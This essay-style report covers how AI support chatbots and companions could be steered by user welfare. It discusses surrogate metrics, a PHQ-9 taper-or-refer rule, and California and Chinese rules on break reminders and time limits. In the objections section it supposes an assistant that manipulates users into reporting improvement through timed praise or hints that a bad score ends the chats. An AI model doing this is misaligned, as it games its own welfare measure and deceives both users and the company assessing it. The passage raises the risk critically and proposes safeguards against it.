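Early results often predict later ones. At a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 specialists, mostly from technology companies, largely agreed that an effect seldom changes from positive to negative over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that the ability to run more tests is worth the lost reliability. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate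 index closely matched a company's actual revenue over 18 months, whereas decisions that directly maximised revenue in the first few months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach.

These are business outcomes, and two months is a short time in someone's life. Most of the known reversals also came from changes to content quality, which is probably closer to welfare than most of what Netflix tests. Facebook, for instance, switched off several quality rules for some users, including its penalties for clickbait. After a month these people were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. To check a formula for forecasting welfare, a company would need to measure welfare in at least a few long experiments. The workshop concluded that for business outcomes, too, there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

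### Continue, change approach, taper or refer

An average can help a company choose a version, but someone using it also needs help that fits their own progress. A support assistant for depression could ask users to complete the PHQ-9 every two weeks and follow a simple rule:

- *Continue* while the person is still improving.
- *Taper* once they have improved reliably, scored below 10, and stayed there for two checks in a row.
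- *Change approach* if they are still unwell and have gone three checks without clear further improvement.
- *Refer* them to a professional if they get reliably worse or if a change of approach doesn't help. Any sign that they may be planning suicide means getting human help immediately, whatever their score.

The table follows three invented users. As before, a change of at least 6 points counts as reliable.

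| Week | Early responder | Plateaued user | Deteriorating user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 22 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | |
| 8 | 7 | 13 | |

The early responder has improved reliably by week 2, but the assistant waits until week 4 because some sudden improvements don't last. Then it stops sending reminders, helps the person write down what worked, and asks for a PHQ-9 score once a month. The exercises stay available, and if the score rises above 10 again, the assistant offers to start again.

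The plateaued user reaches week 8 with no clear improvement since week 2. Continuing the same way is unlikely to help, but the assistant shouldn't end its help either, since this person still has moderate depression and some therapy patients improve again after a plateau. The assistant asks whether they have tried the exercises in daily life. If they have only discussed their gloomy thoughts, it might suggest planning one outing a week instead. If they make no progress after another month, it helps them find a therapist.

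The deteriorating user's two-point rise at week 2 could easily be measurement error, so the assistant asks what has changed and repeats the questionnaire a few days later. By week 4 the rise is six points, so the assistant helps them book an appointment and prepare what to say. It stays available until they have seen someone, because ending the conversation could leave them with no help.

Repeating a questionnaire after a worrying result also prevents many false alarms. If a person whose welfare hasn't changed has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm at each check, 47% of such people will have at least one false alarm over six checks. Acting only when a repeat test a few days later gives the same result cuts this to about 6%, assuming the errors are independent. Someone who may be in immediate danger shouldn't have to wait for the repeat.

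The English trial of progress signals supports the alarm part of this rule, but its patients already had a therapist, while many chatbot users would have to join a waiting list to see one. The case for tapering is weaker. Tapering seems reasonable, but it needs a trial that randomly selects which early responders stop getting reminders.

A tutor could follow a similar rule using unaided test scores, giving fewer hints as the student needs them less and telling the teacher if the student stays stuck. A general assistant usually has no ongoing help to reduce, so it could just ask whether the problem is solved and then stop. For an AI companion, the rule works only if the user has a goal, such as seeing friends twice a week.

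### Objections to steering by welfare

*Surveys miss the people who left.* Even in a paid random sample that includes people who quit, some won't answer, but the company can calculate how much their answers might matter. If 700 of 1,000 people reply and 420 of them have improved, then between 42% and 72% of the full sample improved. That range is far too wide for choosing between two versions that differ by only a few points, so the company needs more replies first. Short experiments have a similar problem because, as Sigerson and colleagues note, they over-represent very active users and can miss people who don't open the product during the test.

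*An assistant can steer people into reporting improvement.* It could praise someone's progress just before the questionnaire, or hint that a bad score will end the conversations they enjoy. An independent survey, sent at a random time outside the app, prevents the simplest of these tricks, but it can't fully correct for an assistant that has spent two months convincing someone they are better. For depression, believing that life has improved may even be a small part of getting better. Answers to factual questions, such as how often someone left home last week, are harder to influence, though people can still answer inaccurately.

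*Monitoring people's mental state invades their privacy.* This objection is strongest against alarms, because an alarm requires monitoring one identifiable person, while a company can approve a release using averages from volunteers. China's draft rules on AI companions would have made providers assess users' emotions (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which would have meant analysing a great many private conversations. Adults should be able to refuse such monitoring, and a company that does it for safety shouldn't use the results to sell ads.

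Children are a harder case. California's new law on companion chatbots, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, requires companies to act on credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must also tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of risk. This could save lives, but it may also stop some teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, including a few who may have nobody else to tell.

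The rule above mostly stops the company from prompting people to come back when they have had enough. They remain free to return, so it isn't paternalistic in the way that locking them out would be. Companies already decide how often to send notifications, and sending fewer is no more paternalistic than sending more. But an assistant that keeps asking a lonely man whether he really needs to talk tonight would be unkind, and he may have nothing better to do. It could ask him once how much he wants to use it, then follow his answer until he changes his mind.

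Some companies will lose revenue, at least for a while. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on it at first but more after a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A company whose users cancel once their one problem is solved may not see a similar recovery. Health insurers could pay the company for each person who gets reliably better, but that would give it a reason to recruit people in their worst week, when many would soon improve anyway. Regulation can help by imposing the same cost on competitors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though the law limits how long children can use some chatbots.

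### Time limits and break reminders

Reducing use is a much simpler target than improving welfare, and lawmakers have begun to write it into law.

| Rule or feature | What it involves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours, for users the company knows are minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law | For under-18s, default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, plus usage reminders | Signed on 10 September 2026; limits start on 1 July 2027 |
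| China's rules on human-like AI services | In the December 2025 draft, a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use | Final rules in force since 15 July 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Suggestions to take a break during long sessions | Introduced in August 2025 |

Under SB 243, the reminder must also tell the user that the chatbot isn't human. Adam's Law removes this requirement (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*) and replaces it with a longer list of duties. The removal takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new limits start, so California will apparently have neither the requirement nor the limits for the first half of the year.

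Parents can change the new limits, but the company can't change them for a child whose account has no linked parent. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone, so adults whose age it hasn't determined could face the same limits.

Five Chinese government agencies issued the final measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as a response to addiction and other psychological harm. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft also required emotional companion services to let people leave easily,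 though the final wording may differ. Providers must now submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

There is little evidence on whether reminders or limits help chatbot users. Loneliness fell slightly in the trial that blocked AI assistants for fourteen days, but a total block is very different from a message suggesting a break. Few people would see a reminder that appears every three hours. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day, and a teenager who talks to a companion in six separate 50-minute sessions a day might never see one.

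A reminder could still help someone who keeps going on impulse. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person using the "much harder to put down" version looks at an average of four items after they would rather have left. If a reminder always made them reconsider after two unwanted items, the average would fall to 1.44, and the net benefit of the visit would rise from 1 to about 3.6. But a real reminder runs on a timer, and the app can't detect when a person stops wanting to be there, so the reminder may interrupt something useful or come an hour too late.

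A fixed limit can cause more damage because it counts all minutes the same. A 16-year-old might use a chatbot for three hours of maths practice before an exam, getting hints but solving every problem herself. If the chatbot counts as a companion under Adam's Law, the default limits would stop her after two hours unless a parent had changed them. Another teenager could spend two hours on each of three companion apps from different companies, because the daily limit applies to each company separately.

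Other parts of Adam's Law address how chatbots behave rather than how long children use them. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that children need to return often, or flattering them excessively. These rules could reduce manipulative responses to goodbyes without shortening useful conversations, though companies will have to decide what counts as excessive flattery.

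### Why less use can be worse

An assistant trained to minimise use could easily succeed by being so unhelpful that people give up. Even an honest attempt to keep treatment short would fail people who improve slowly.

Suppose a fourth user of the depression assistant also starts at 16 and improves by one point every two weeks. At week 8, she scores 12 and the plateaued user scores 13. Their scores and total use are nearly the same, but she is still getting better. If she continues at the same rate, she will reach 9 by week 14.

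The assistant can't be sure whether she is responding slowly or has plateaued. Her score has fallen by 3 points over the last three checks while the plateaued user's hasn't changed, but measurement error could produce a difference that small. Given that doubt, it is reasonable to try a new approach while continuing to help, since both users then have a chance to improve. An eight-week cap would cut the slow responder off while she was still getting better.
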